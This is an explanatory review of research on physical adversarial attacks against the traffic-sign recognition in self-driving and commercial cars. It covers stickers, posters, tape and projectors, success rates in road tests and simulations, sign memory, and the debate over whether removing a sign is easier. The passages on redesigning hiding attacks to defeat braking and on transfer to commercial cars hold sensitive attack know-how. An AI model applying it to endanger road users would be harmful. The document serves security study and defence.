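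Neither account gave success rates or the full algorithm. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, published in 2018 by the same group, including Dawn Song, provided both. YOLO v2 divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, 1,805 in all. The new method lowered the highest stop-sign probability among those boxes. The group's early patterns had stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the method also placed and rotated the sign at random during optimisation.

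The researchers began filming each altered sign from about 9 metres away and stopped when it left the camera's view. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the sign. Each test had between 209 and 249 frames.

| Test | YOLO v2, poster | YOLO v2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 58.9 |
| Outdoors | 72.5 | 63.5 | 40.2 | 18.9 |

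The attack was weaker outdoors in every case, especially against Faster R-CNN, which it was not designed to fool. That detector reported a sign only when at least 80 percent confident, which made the attacker's task easier. The paper gives no figures for an unaltered sign in the same conditions, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors. The stickers worked especially poorly when part of the sign was out of the frame. Poor light, sharp angles and longer distances also defeated the attack, because the camera then recorded little more than the sign's shape, main colour and lettering.

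The same paper also reports an appearing attack, in which printed stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLO detect stop signs in 25 to 79 percent of frames, depending on the video. The researchers filmed the stickers from within about 3 metres and called the results preliminary. This attack was more sensitive than the hiding attack to size, surroundings and camera movement.

The group did not test either attack from a moving car, leaving that to later work. Chen and colleagues reported such a test in April 2018. They used EOT to alter the red area of a stop sign, leaving the white lettering unchanged so that people could still recognise it. They designed their signs to make Faster R-CNN report a person, a sports ball or anything other than a stop sign. In a car park, they put each one beside an ordinary stop sign and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away at 8 to 24 km/h, filming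 through the windscreen with a phone.

Faster R-CNN detected the ordinary stop sign in every frame. Of the three altered signs, it recognised the one meant to be labelled "person" as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and the other two in none of 445 and none of 367. The intended labels were harder to produce: the detector reported a person in 190 frames of the first video and a sports ball in about 160 of the second, and usually found nothing in the rest. This is the clearest result in the dispute because an ordinary sign stood beside each altered one, which rules out distance and poor light as the cause of the failures. But the researchers knew the detector's weights, drove slowly, and ran the detector on the recordings afterwards.

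### Visible changes and unfamiliar detectors

The car-park test showed that a pattern can fool a detector throughout most of an approach, which answers the question Lu and colleagues asked in 2017. The faint perturbations that made adversarial examples famous did not do this in any of these tests.

Both groups needed large, visible changes. Chen and colleagues tested how much this mattered by also making a subtler version of each sign. In 15 indoor photographs per sign, the stronger versions kept Faster R-CNN from detecting a stop sign 73 to 93 percent of the time, and the subtler ones 13 to 53 percent. They left the subtler signs out of the driving test. They expected people to notice the changes to the stronger signs but probably still recognise them as stop signs. Even the stronger signs failed from 1.5 metres away at 60 degrees, an angle the researchers had not simulated.

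Success also depended on the detector. Chen and colleagues ran the same indoor photographs through seven other models. Six of them found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign, and the seventh found one in 12. The "person" sign worked better against some models. One other version of Faster R-CNN recognised the stop sign in only 1 photograph, while another recognised it in all 15. Evidently, detectors with the same general design do not necessarily share the same weakness. Lu, Sibai and Fabry similarly found, in a statistical analysis of their tests, that the choice of detector predicted success better than the sign's distance or whether it was digital or printed.

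Lu and colleagues were right that a sign's success in fooling a classifier is weak evidence that it will fool a detector, and that the early adversarial signs posed little threat to the detectors they tested. But they underestimated what an attacker could achieve by optimising for the detector itself. Neither group tested a car's complete driving system, or showed that an attacker could succeed reliably without knowing which detector the car used.

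### Why an average over frames can mislead

Both groups also assumed that a car would decide by something like a majority vote. Lu and colleagues found this reassuring, since the sign was recognized correctly in most frames. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* used the same assumption to argue that its attack was serious, because YOLO missed the sign in most frames. But a car might need far fewer correct frames than a majority. Outdoors, the stickers hid the sign from YOLO in 146 of 230 frames, and YOLO detected it in the other 84.

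In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues describe settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software under which it starts tracking an object after four consecutive detections and stops after six consecutive misses. At 20 frames per second, four frames take a fifth of a second, in which a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres. An attack that succeeds in most frames can still fail if the software detects the object in four consecutive frames at the right distance.

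Wang and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 sticker attack on YOLO v2. In a set-up like the original, the attack succeeded in 61.0 percent of frames within about 9 metres, close to the 63.5 percent first reported. They then put the sign at the roadside and filmed it as a camera in a passing car would, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. The table gives YOLO's detection rates in percent.

| Distance | Unaltered sign | Sign with stickers |
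|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100 | 58.2 |
| 5–10 m | 100 | 90.0 |
| 10–15 m | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| 15–20 m | 31.3 | 34.6 |
| 20–25 m | 0 | 0.1 |
| 25–45 m | 0 | 0 |

The attack had an average success rate of 71.2 percent across nine distance bands. Most of this came from distances at which YOLO could not detect an ordinary sign either. By the same calculation, the unaltered sign would have a "success rate" of 66.4 percent. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO detected the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without them.

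That stretch matters because a car must detect the sign while it still has room to stop. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance from 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) at about 15 metres, which implies about 10 metres from 25 miles per hour. In their simulation, which used the measured detection rates, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour stopped for the altered sign in all ten runs.

An average success rate can also make a dangerous attack look weak. Suppose a detector normally sees a sign from 20 metres, and an attack hides the sign until the car is 10 metres away. In a video of the last 20 metres, filmed at constant speed, the attack would succeed in 50 percent of the frames. In a video that began at 9 metres, as in the 2018 tests, it would succeed in none. Yet a car travelling at 48 km/h would detect the sign too late to stop for it. To identify such attacks, testers have to report detection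 at each distance, with an unaltered sign for comparison, and relate the results to the car's speed and braking distance.

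## Tests on commercial cars

In nearly all of the road-sign tests, researchers attacked public detectors whose weights they could inspect. Commercial cars use models that an attacker cannot inspect, and other software decides which detections the driver sees. Wang and colleagues, who consider transfer the realistic threat to such cars, tried three published hiding attacks on four of them. The attacks worked in two of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model.

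### Four cars on a rooftop

The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from four of the best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers list five candidates (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they tested. The first car could recognise stop signs, the second could recognise stop signs and speed limits, and the third and fourth could recognise speed limits, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

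Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands. The researchers tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may fit different cameras to different models.

Wang's group chose three attacks that had already fooled an unfamiliar model in a physical test: the 2018 sticker attack, first tested on YOLO v2 from within about 9 metres, one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack by Jia, Lu and colleagues. None had public code, so the group rebuilt them and checked each against its original target. The rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of frames, compared with published rates of 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 percent. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the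 cars.

The researchers computed each attack on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. They then drove each car towards the printed signs on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away and travelling at 5 mph (8 km/h), the highest speed allowed there. They made three runs for each combination, on sunny afternoons.

The researchers judged each attack by what the car displayed. The display was correct if it showed a stop sign before the car passed the sign, or a speed limit as the car passed, which is when these cars show a new limit. If the display was correct, the attack had failed. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs correctly in every run.

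| Attack | Published success on unfamiliar models | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 sticker attack | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average, or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

Both successful attacks were against the second car's stop-sign function, and they worked in all three runs. The sticker attack worked when computed on Faster R-CNN but not on YOLO v5, and the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only when computed on YOLO v5. Neither attack hid the speed limit from the same car. Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate never did, although Jia's group had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

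The fall from 51.6 to 6.7 percent also compares two different measures. The published rates are mostly the share of frames in which an attack fooled a research model, while the rates for the cars depend only on whether the display was wrong at the end of an approach.

With only three runs per combination, some of the 28 failures could be attacks that work occasionally. An attack that worked 30 percent of the time would fail three times in a row in about one case out of three. Wang and colleagues thought a few more runs were unlikely to change the outcome, because the results never varied within a combination. Thirty runs each would have taken long enough for the sunlight to change. Still, the 84 failed runs make it very unlikely that these attacks hide signs from commercial cars about half the time.

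The university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) emphasised how cheap and easy sticker attacks were and said the researchers had shown that sign-recognition systems could miss real signs or detect nonexistent ones. That is true of some attacks on some systems, but a reader would not guess from the announcement that most of the hiding attacks in the car tests had failed.

### Sign memory

During the tests, the researchers noticed that once the second car had detected a stop sign, it kept showing the sign until it had driven past. They suspected that the car was storing the sign and its location, so they designed a separate experiment to check.

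The researchers parked each car, held up an unaltered sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. If the car had not kept the sign in memory, its display should have shown nothing there. The second car went on displaying the stop sign until it passed the empty spot, and the second, third and fourth cars displayed the speed limit as they passed it, even after a minute. The first car did not keep the sign in memory in any of the tests.

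Ordinary object tracking cannot explain a minute's delay, because a tracker typically drops an object within about 3 seconds of last detecting it. These cars apparently kept the sign in memory until they reached its position, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

Sign memory makes a hiding attack harder. The car has to detect a stop sign only once, so the attacker has to prevent detection throughout the approach. It also makes an appearing attack easier, because one false detection is enough to put a non-existent sign on the display.

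### From single frames to a whole approach

To see how large the effect could be, divide the approach into m equal segments, each just long enough for the car to detect a sign and store it. Let x be the probability that an attack succeeds in any one segment, and suppose that success in one segment does not affect the chance of success in another.

A hiding attack has to succeed in the first segment, the second and so on up to the last. The chance of that is x multiplied by itself m times. An appearing attack fails overall only if it fails in every segment. It fails in one segment with probability 1 − x, and in all of them with probability (1 − x) to the power m. The system-level success rates are therefore

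$$S_{\text{hiding}}=x^m \qquad\qquad S_{\text{appearing}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

Suppose there are five segments. A hiding attack that succeeds 90 percent of the time in each segment has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of hiding the sign throughout. An appearing attack that succeeds 10 percent of the time in each segment has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of producing a false sign at least once. An average over frames would give success rates of 90 percent and 10 percent, respectively.

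| Success in each segment | Hiding attack over five segments | Appearing attack over five segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |
| 99% | 95% | nearly 100% |

If a car can detect a sign from distance d, travels at speed v, and needs time t to store what it sees, the number of segments is m = d/(vt). The memory experiment showed that 1 second is long enough for these cars, but they might need less. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, a storage time of 1 second gives about 2 segments, while a storage time of one frame at 20 frames per second gives about 45. An attack with a 90 percent chance of success in each segment would have a 79 percent chance of hiding the sign in the first case and about a 1 percent chance in the second.

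Real attacks do not succeed equally at every distance. For measurements in n equal distance bands with success rates f₁ to fₙ, Wang and colleagues use

$$S_{\text{hiding}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of memory segments that fit inside one band. The researchers applied this formula to printed stop signs filmed outdoors at distances of 0 to 30 metres, using the detectors the attacks were designed for. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second because the cars' real storage time is unknown.

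| Hiding attack and detector | Average over frames | System-level estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 sticker attack, YOLO v2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing*, YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The sticker attack's result depends mostly on its low success rate between 5 and 10 metres, where it hid the sign in only 10 percent of frames. It hid the sign in 99.9 to 100 percent of frames beyond 20 metres, but YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary sign at that range. Excluding that range lowers the average success rate to 35 percent but barely changes the product of the rates across distances, because the excluded rates are close to 1.

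Accounting for sign memory raises the measured success rate of appearing attacks instead of lowering it. When the attacker knew the detector, the hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* was about three times as successful as the paper's appearing attack, judged by frames. With sign memory included, the appearing attack succeeded 88 percent of the time and the hiding attack 45 percent. On six unfamiliar detectors, the rates were 64 percent for the appearing attack and 12 percent for the hiding attack.

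The correction can also change which improvements seem worthwhile. *Seeing isn't Believing* introduced a nested pattern, with one part meant to work close up and another at a distance. This design raised the frame-level success rate of an appearing attack from under 70 to over 80 percent. It raised the estimated system-level rate only from 98 to 100 percent, because the simpler pattern would already have caused a false sign detection on nearly every approach.

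### Why the attacks failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars. It cannot be the only reason, because all six attack combinations failed against the first car, which had no sign memory. Both successes were against the second car, which did have it, the opposite of what one would expect if memory were the main obstacle. At least part of the explanation must be that patterns computed on YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN often did not transfer to the cars' own models.

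The first car is not a perfect control, however. The researchers counted an attack as failed if the display showed the stop sign before the car passed it, so an attack could count as failed even if a car without memory recognised the sign only briefly. The attacks did not hide the sign from the first car for the whole approach, but they may have hidden it for part of the way.

The slow driving also made it harder for the attacks to succeed. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. With a storage time of 1 second and 90 percent success in each segment, the simple formula gives a hiding attack a 10 percent chance of success at 5 mph and a 68 percent chance at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the rooftop might have worked at normal speed.

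The two successes were impressive because, under the same formula, an attack would need to succeed in about 99 percent of one-second segments to have an even chance of hiding the sign in all three runs. The two patterns seem to have exploited a consistent weakness in the second car's stop-sign detector. Wang and colleagues speculate that the manufacturer might have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or that newer model designs take a long time to reach production, but they could not inspect the software to check.

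As further support, they note that the formula also predicts low success for transferred attacks. The three attacks succeeded in an average of 39 percent of frames on the six unfamiliar detectors, and the formula reduces this to about 13 percent, not far from the 6.7 percent on the cars. But the 13 percent assumes speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The actual test was run at 5 mph, which gave the cars several times as many chances to detect each sign, so the prediction would be lower. The rough agreement therefore does little to confirm the explanation.

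The formula also assumes that segments are independent, which is doubtful for a printed sign. The ink, light and detector stay the same throughout an approach, so a pattern that works in one segment is more likely to work in the next. If every segment of an approach had the same outcome, a hiding attack with 90 percent success in each of five segments would hide the sign on 90 percent of approaches instead of 59 percent. An appearing attack with 10 percent success in each would work on only 10 percent of approaches instead of 41 percent. Assuming independence therefore probably underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates appearing attacks.

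The assumption matters less for the uneven rates measured on real patterns. If a single detected frame is enough for the car to store the sign, a hiding attack's overall success rate can't exceed its rate in its worst distance band, whether or not the segments are independent. The overall rate is therefore at most 10 percent for the sticker attack, about 3 percent for the attack by Jia's group, and 57 percent for the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*.

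Sign memory could help testers separate the explanations. They could park a car with this feature at a chosen distance from the altered sign, show the sign for one second, hide it and then drive past. The car's display would show whether it had detected the sign from that distance. Repeating the test at different distances along the approach would show whether an attack failed everywhere or in only a few places.

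The researchers kept the light in the rooftop test between 25,000 and 30,000 lux to make the runs comparable, so the failed attacks do not show whether changes in light protect a car. Stored maps cannot explain the failures either, since no map would list a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

### Hiding a sign until it is too late to brake

The rooftop test counts an attack as failed even if the stop sign appears on the display only 5 metres before the junction, which would be too late for a car at normal speed to stop. The same group, Wang and colleagues, had examined this problem two years earlier in a 2023 simulation study, which judged attacks by whether a self-driving car crossed the stop line.

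The researchers started from detection rates measured on printed signs at the roadside, as in their repeat of the 2018 sticker test. In a driving simulator, they then removed detections from a virtual car's input at the rate the real signs had been missed. If an attack hid the sign in 60 percent of real frames at some distance, the program deleted each detection at that distance with a probability of 60 percent. A tracker, a route planner and a speed controller acted on the remaining detections.

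The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The pairings' average frame-level success ranged from 5 to 71 percent, but none caused a violation at any speed at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. In each case, the car began tracking the sign before reaching its minimum braking distance.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they changed the sizes at which the optimisation simulated the sign. Earlier attacks had sampled sizes evenly, but a camera on an approaching car records the sign at small sizes in more frames than at large ones. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The sign therefore grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly as it gets close. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional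 to 1/s², so it appears about 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as about 80 pixels wide. The new attack sampled sizes in those proportions.

The second change was to concentrate the attack on distances where hiding the sign could affect the outcome. These lie between the car's minimum braking distance and the detector's maximum range, because a closer car cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign, and a more distant one cannot detect the sign anyway.

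| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original | Violations, redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker attack, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia, Lu and colleagues, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

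Each rate comes from ten runs, and the 10 percent in the fourth row required an extra term that smoothed the pattern. Together, the two changes raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, while changing the sampling alone raised it by 20 and changing the range alone raised it by 28.

In the last row, the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in at least 93 percent of frames beyond 20 metres, roughly the braking distance at 35 mph, but in no frames between 5 and 10 metres. The formula for hiding attacks therefore gives this attack a success rate of zero, even though the car crossed the stop line every time in the simulation. A rooftop test of the display would presumably also count it as a failure.

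The display test measures whether the driver would ever see the sign, and the simulation measures whether the car would stop for it. A useful test on a commercial car would also record the distance at which the sign first appeared on the display.

In the simulation, a printed T-shirt meant to hide its wearer from detectors caused collisions in about 47 percent of runs even without the redesign, and in about 82 percent with it. A pedestrian seems a more promising target than a stop sign, though these results also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

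No one has shown that the redesigned sign attack works on cars like those tested on the rooftop. Wang and colleagues left it out of those tests because it had not been shown to transfer to unfamiliar models. The simulated tracker also had no sign memory. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) gives the gap between frame-level and system-level results as a central reason to test attacks on moving hardware, where a wrong detection can affect how the vehicle moves next.

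### Screened signs and a strip of tape

Two older tests had more success with commercial systems, and both tried to make a car misread a speed limit rather than miss it. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car electronics supplier Harman attacked a production car without knowing the model it used to read signs. They expected fewer than 5 percent of their signs to transfer to the car.

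To avoid printing hundreds of failures, the researchers first displayed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television. They photographed each sign from 7 to 15 metres away and at angles of up to 45 degrees, then tested the images on a different classifier from the one used to compute the pattern. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90 percent of the positions from which it classified the original correctly. The researchers chose a smaller set of these by hand, partly for how little the changes stood out, and printed them at full size.

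The researchers drove the car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h over several hours of changing daylight, reading the results from the car's internal data network. About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. This is better evidence about variation in speed and daylight than the rooftop study, although the researchers did not measure either effect separately.

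The 40 percent is a share of the signs that had survived two rounds of selection, not of all the signs the method produced. It also includes signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. But they counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, even though in an attack meant to hide signs, it would be a success.

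Selection may explain much of the difference from the rooftop study. Wang's group tried six stop-sign patterns on their second car, and two worked. An attacker who rented the same model could have found those two in an afternoon and used only them. None of the other 24 combinations of car and pattern worked, so even a patient attacker would need to happen on a vulnerable car or test far more patterns.

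In 2020, the security company McAfee reported a much simpler attack on 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X cars. Its researchers began with computed stickers that made the cars' Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers one at a time and eventually found that a single strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 centimetres) long, caused the same error. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3, presumably making the digit look more like an 8.

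The tape was an adversarial example made without calculating a pattern. It was a very coarse alteration, one dark bar on a white background, so blur, small rotations and printing errors would have little effect on it.

The tape could also affect how the car drove. Some of these Teslas let the driver set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by pulling the lever twice. When a driver did this after the camera had misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee found that this seemed to work only on the first version of the feature, and described the research as "highly academic".

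The result was already partly out of date when it appeared. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not seem to be fooled, although McAfee's testing of it was very limited. Many older cars with the vulnerable camera were still on the road, and neither company had announced plans to fix them.

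The effect of sign memory on this kind of attack depends on which reading the car keeps, which the rooftop study did not test. If a car keeps its first reading of a speed limit, the attack has to work when the sign is far away. If each new reading replaces the last, only the final moments before the car passes the sign matter.

### Signs that are not there

Commercial cars have been more vulnerable to appearing attacks than to hiding attacks, as the theory of sign memory would predict. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes an early example, in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University used a drone to project a speed-limit sign onto a building beside a narrow street. A Mobileye 630 Pro, a driver-assistance unit fitted to a Renault Captur, alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The unit could not control the car. The projection imitated a real sign, so the unit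 may have read it correctly and failed only to detect that it was fake.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a newer attack. They used an image generator that works from written descriptions and steered it towards pictures that a car's detector would label as a particular sign but that people would take for graffiti or advertising.

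The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two commercial cars from leading brands past them, ten times for each arrangement. Some posters were directly ahead and others to one side. They wanted the cars to report a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign, and an observer in the back seat watched the display. After each pass, they drove the car away and made sure its sign memory had cleared. The attack succeeded in 97 percent of all passes.

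Sign memory may not fully explain the large gap between this result and the 6.7 percent for hiding attacks, because the new attack also transferred unusually well between models. In digital tests with public detectors, its fake stop sign succeeded 82.7 percent of the time on average across eight models. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* averaged 17.0 percent and rarely fooled any model except the one used to compute it. A fairer test of the theory would compare hiding and appearing attacks that transfer equally well, using the same cars for both.

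The posters were more conspicuous than the idea suggests. In a survey of 121 people, 21 percent thought the attack images contained a real sign, compared with 90 percent for an ordinary sign, but only 41 percent thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. The attack also relied on more than a loose resemblance to a sign. When Ma and colleagues removed the part of the optimisation that targeted the detector's response, the success rate in digital tests fell below 1 percent.

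Distance also matters for appearing attacks when the aim is to change how a car drives. In a simulation, a virtual car stopped for the new fake stop sign in all ten runs, but never for the older ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to range. In outdoor tests with YOLO v3, the new poster worked from as far as 30 metres, while the one from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked only from about 15. A single late detection may be enough to make a sign appear on the display, but too late for the car to stop.

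Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of light, using a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo system rather than the two cars. The fake stop sign succeeded in 85 percent of frames in sunshine, 75 percent under cloud and 48 percent at night, in about 80 lux of light. The fake speed limit succeeded in 97 to 99 percent of frames in all three conditions. They argue that sign memory could raise system-level success to 100 percent even at night, since a single detection would be enough. That is plausible for a car whose detector responds to the poster in about half of all frames, but they tested the commercial cars only on a sunny afternoon.

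## The argument that removing the sign is easier

At a 2019 conference in Montréal, Nicholas Frosst joked about the fear that a car might drive through an altered stop sign. Synced's *Google Brain's Nicholas Frosst on Adversarial Examples and Emotional Responses* reports his objection that an attacker "could just take the stop sign down" and that this was a lot easier. The objection would apply even if printed patterns reliably hid signs from cars.

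A reader had already made this argument in August 2017, in a comment on Schneier's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on a security blog. The reader doubted that teenagers would bother with adversarial examples, because they would need computing power and some knowledge of the car's model, and could already cause more mayhem by swapping road signs by hand.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, made the argument more fully in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They thanked Frosst for his comments, so the paper is not independent of his remark. They argued that the stickers made by Eykholt's group took much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign, or knocking it over. A camera can't detect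 a sign lying on the ground, whatever the light, the viewing angle or the image size, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. Serban, Poll and Visser made the same point in *Adversarial Examples* (2018) and asked researchers who claim a security threat to compare the resources their attack needs with those needed for other ways of reaching the same goal.

### The argument step by step

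Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The attacker wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping and does not care how this happens.
2. Anyone who can put stickers on a sign can also cover it or take it down.
3. Covering or removing the sign takes less skill than computing a pattern, and it works more reliably.
4. An attacker who has several ways to reach a goal chooses the easiest one that works.
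5. This attacker would therefore not choose a subtle perturbation, and a threat model that allows only small changes to the sign describes the attacker badly.

Gilmer and colleagues drew a conclusion about threat models, aimed mainly at research on defences. They counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker is given a randomly chosen image and may change it only by a small, fixed amount. A classifier that resists such changes is no help against someone who puts a bag over the sign. They also looked for a real product whose attackers would need an altered image that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

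Defences also have a cost, because many of them make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a defence loses L percentage points of accuracy when nobody attacks and gains G points when somebody does. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worthwhile only if the share of images under attack, p, satisfies

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

A defence that lost 1 percentage point of accuracy on unaltered images and gained 13 on altered ones would reduce total errors only if attackers had altered more than 7.1 percent of the images. Gilmer and colleagues report the same threshold for one defended classifier. Attackers seem unlikely to alter one road sign in fourteen, though an error they cause could be more harmful than an ordinary one.

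### Why adversarial examples can still matter

Adversarial examples may still be important even if removing a sign is easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe attackers who have good reason to fool a model, such as someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter. The streamer cannot remove the match, because the audience wants to watch it. Carlini (2021) urges researchers to study real systems, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, with realistic threat models.

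Frosst was working on a defence against adversarial examples, and his broader complaint was that researchers expected models to behave the same way on changed data. Catherine Olsson's post *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) treats adversarial examples as a proof of concept. Whether or not anyone ever puts a sticker on a stop sign, they show that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes.

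Goodfellow disagreed in part with the rest of Gilmer's group. In a separate passage, he argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against several models. By that standard, a pattern that caused the same error every time would be worth studying even if such errors were extremely rare in ordinary traffic.

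### Five ways to interfere with a sign

The table compares five attacks on a stop sign. The entries are judgements based on how each attack works, except for the test results in the last row.

| | Removal | Covering | Fake sign | Stickers | Projected light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Hand tools | A bag or a board | Buying or printing a sign | Computing a pattern, or copying one | Computing a pattern and aiming a projector |
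| Visibility | Missing sign | Covered sign | May look genuine | Marks on a readable sign | Coloured light and a projector nearby |
| Human drivers | Lose the sign | Lose the sign | See a false instruction | Can usually still read the sign | Can probably still recognise the sign |
| Choice of victim | Everyone who passes | Everyone who passes | Everyone who passes | Cars with a vulnerable model | Vulnerable cars that pass while it is on |
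| Duration | Until someone replaces the sign | Until someone uncovers it | Until someone removes it | Until someone cleans the sign | As long as the attacker wants |
| Reliability | Always hides the sign from cameras | Always, if fully covered | High if the sign looks real | 2 of 30 combinations on commercial cars | 97–100% of frames in dim light, 0.4–58% in brighter light |

Removing or covering a sign clearly takes less skill and works more reliably than an adversarial attack. The threat model from Eykholt and colleagues also supports the argument. They assumed an attacker who might have no control over the car's systems but could modify the objects around it, and such a person can also remove those objects.

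Low reliability matters less to an attacker who has no particular victim in mind. The 2016 blog post *Thoughts on “Adversarial examples in the physical world”* (decomposition.al) cites an early experiment on handwritten digits, in which adversarial examples made for one network fooled another, trained on different images, only 5 to 8 percent of the time. The post suggests that plenty of attackers would be happy with that rate, but stresses how much work the attack requires. Someone who put stickers on a hundred signs might be satisfied with five successes, but could also remove a few signs and succeed every time.

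Stickers take less skill than they may seem to, because only the first attacker has to find the pattern and others could print a copy. McAfee's researchers made a car misread a speed limit with a strip of tape, which took even less skill once they had found where to put it. However, a copied pattern may fail on another model or stop working after a software update, while a bag over the sign would still block the camera's view.

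### What stickers can do that removal cannot

Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack could give the attacker better deniability, or last longer before anyone detects it. Duration matters most when few of the passing cars are vulnerable. Suppose 2,000 cars a day pass a junction and one in 1,000 has a detector that the stickers fool. On average, a vulnerable car arrives every twelve hours. If somebody reports a missing sign and the authorities replace it within six hours, probably no vulnerable car will pass while it is gone. Stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for weeks, because drivers can still read the sign.

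That advantage is plausible, but neither Gilmer's group nor Serban's gives figures on how quickly people report missing signs or clean off stickers. The patterns that worked best in road tests were also large and conspicuous, so an investigator who looked at the sign after a crash would probably notice them.

Stickers can also leave the sign recognisable to human drivers, which might appeal to someone who wanted to discredit self-driving cars or one manufacturer's cars. The two patterns that worked in the rooftop tests hid the stop sign from only one of the cars, which would suit an attacker targeting that model. An attacker who only wanted a crash would have no reason to let most drivers see the sign.

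The argument is weakest when the attacker wants a car to detect a traffic sign that isn't there, because taking down a stop sign cannot make a car brake on an open road. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *Rogue Signs*, altered advertisements and harmless signs so that a model would classify them as traffic signs. Using a fake sign would be easier than altering one of these objects, and Gilmer and colleagues note that many shops sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs printed on them.

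But people can see a fake sign too, so an attacker who wants cars to detect a sign where most people see none has a reason to use an adversarial pattern, such as the posters by Ma and colleagues. Frosst's remark does not cover this case because he was talking about a car that fails to detect a stop sign.

### A projector aimed at one car

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, accept much of the case for removal. They say that patches on a traffic sign, which affect detection continuously, are equivalent to removing or covering it. They propose projecting a pattern onto the sign instead. The attacker can switch the projector on for one vehicle and then off, leaving no marks. The attack requires a clear line of sight to the sign but no physical contact.

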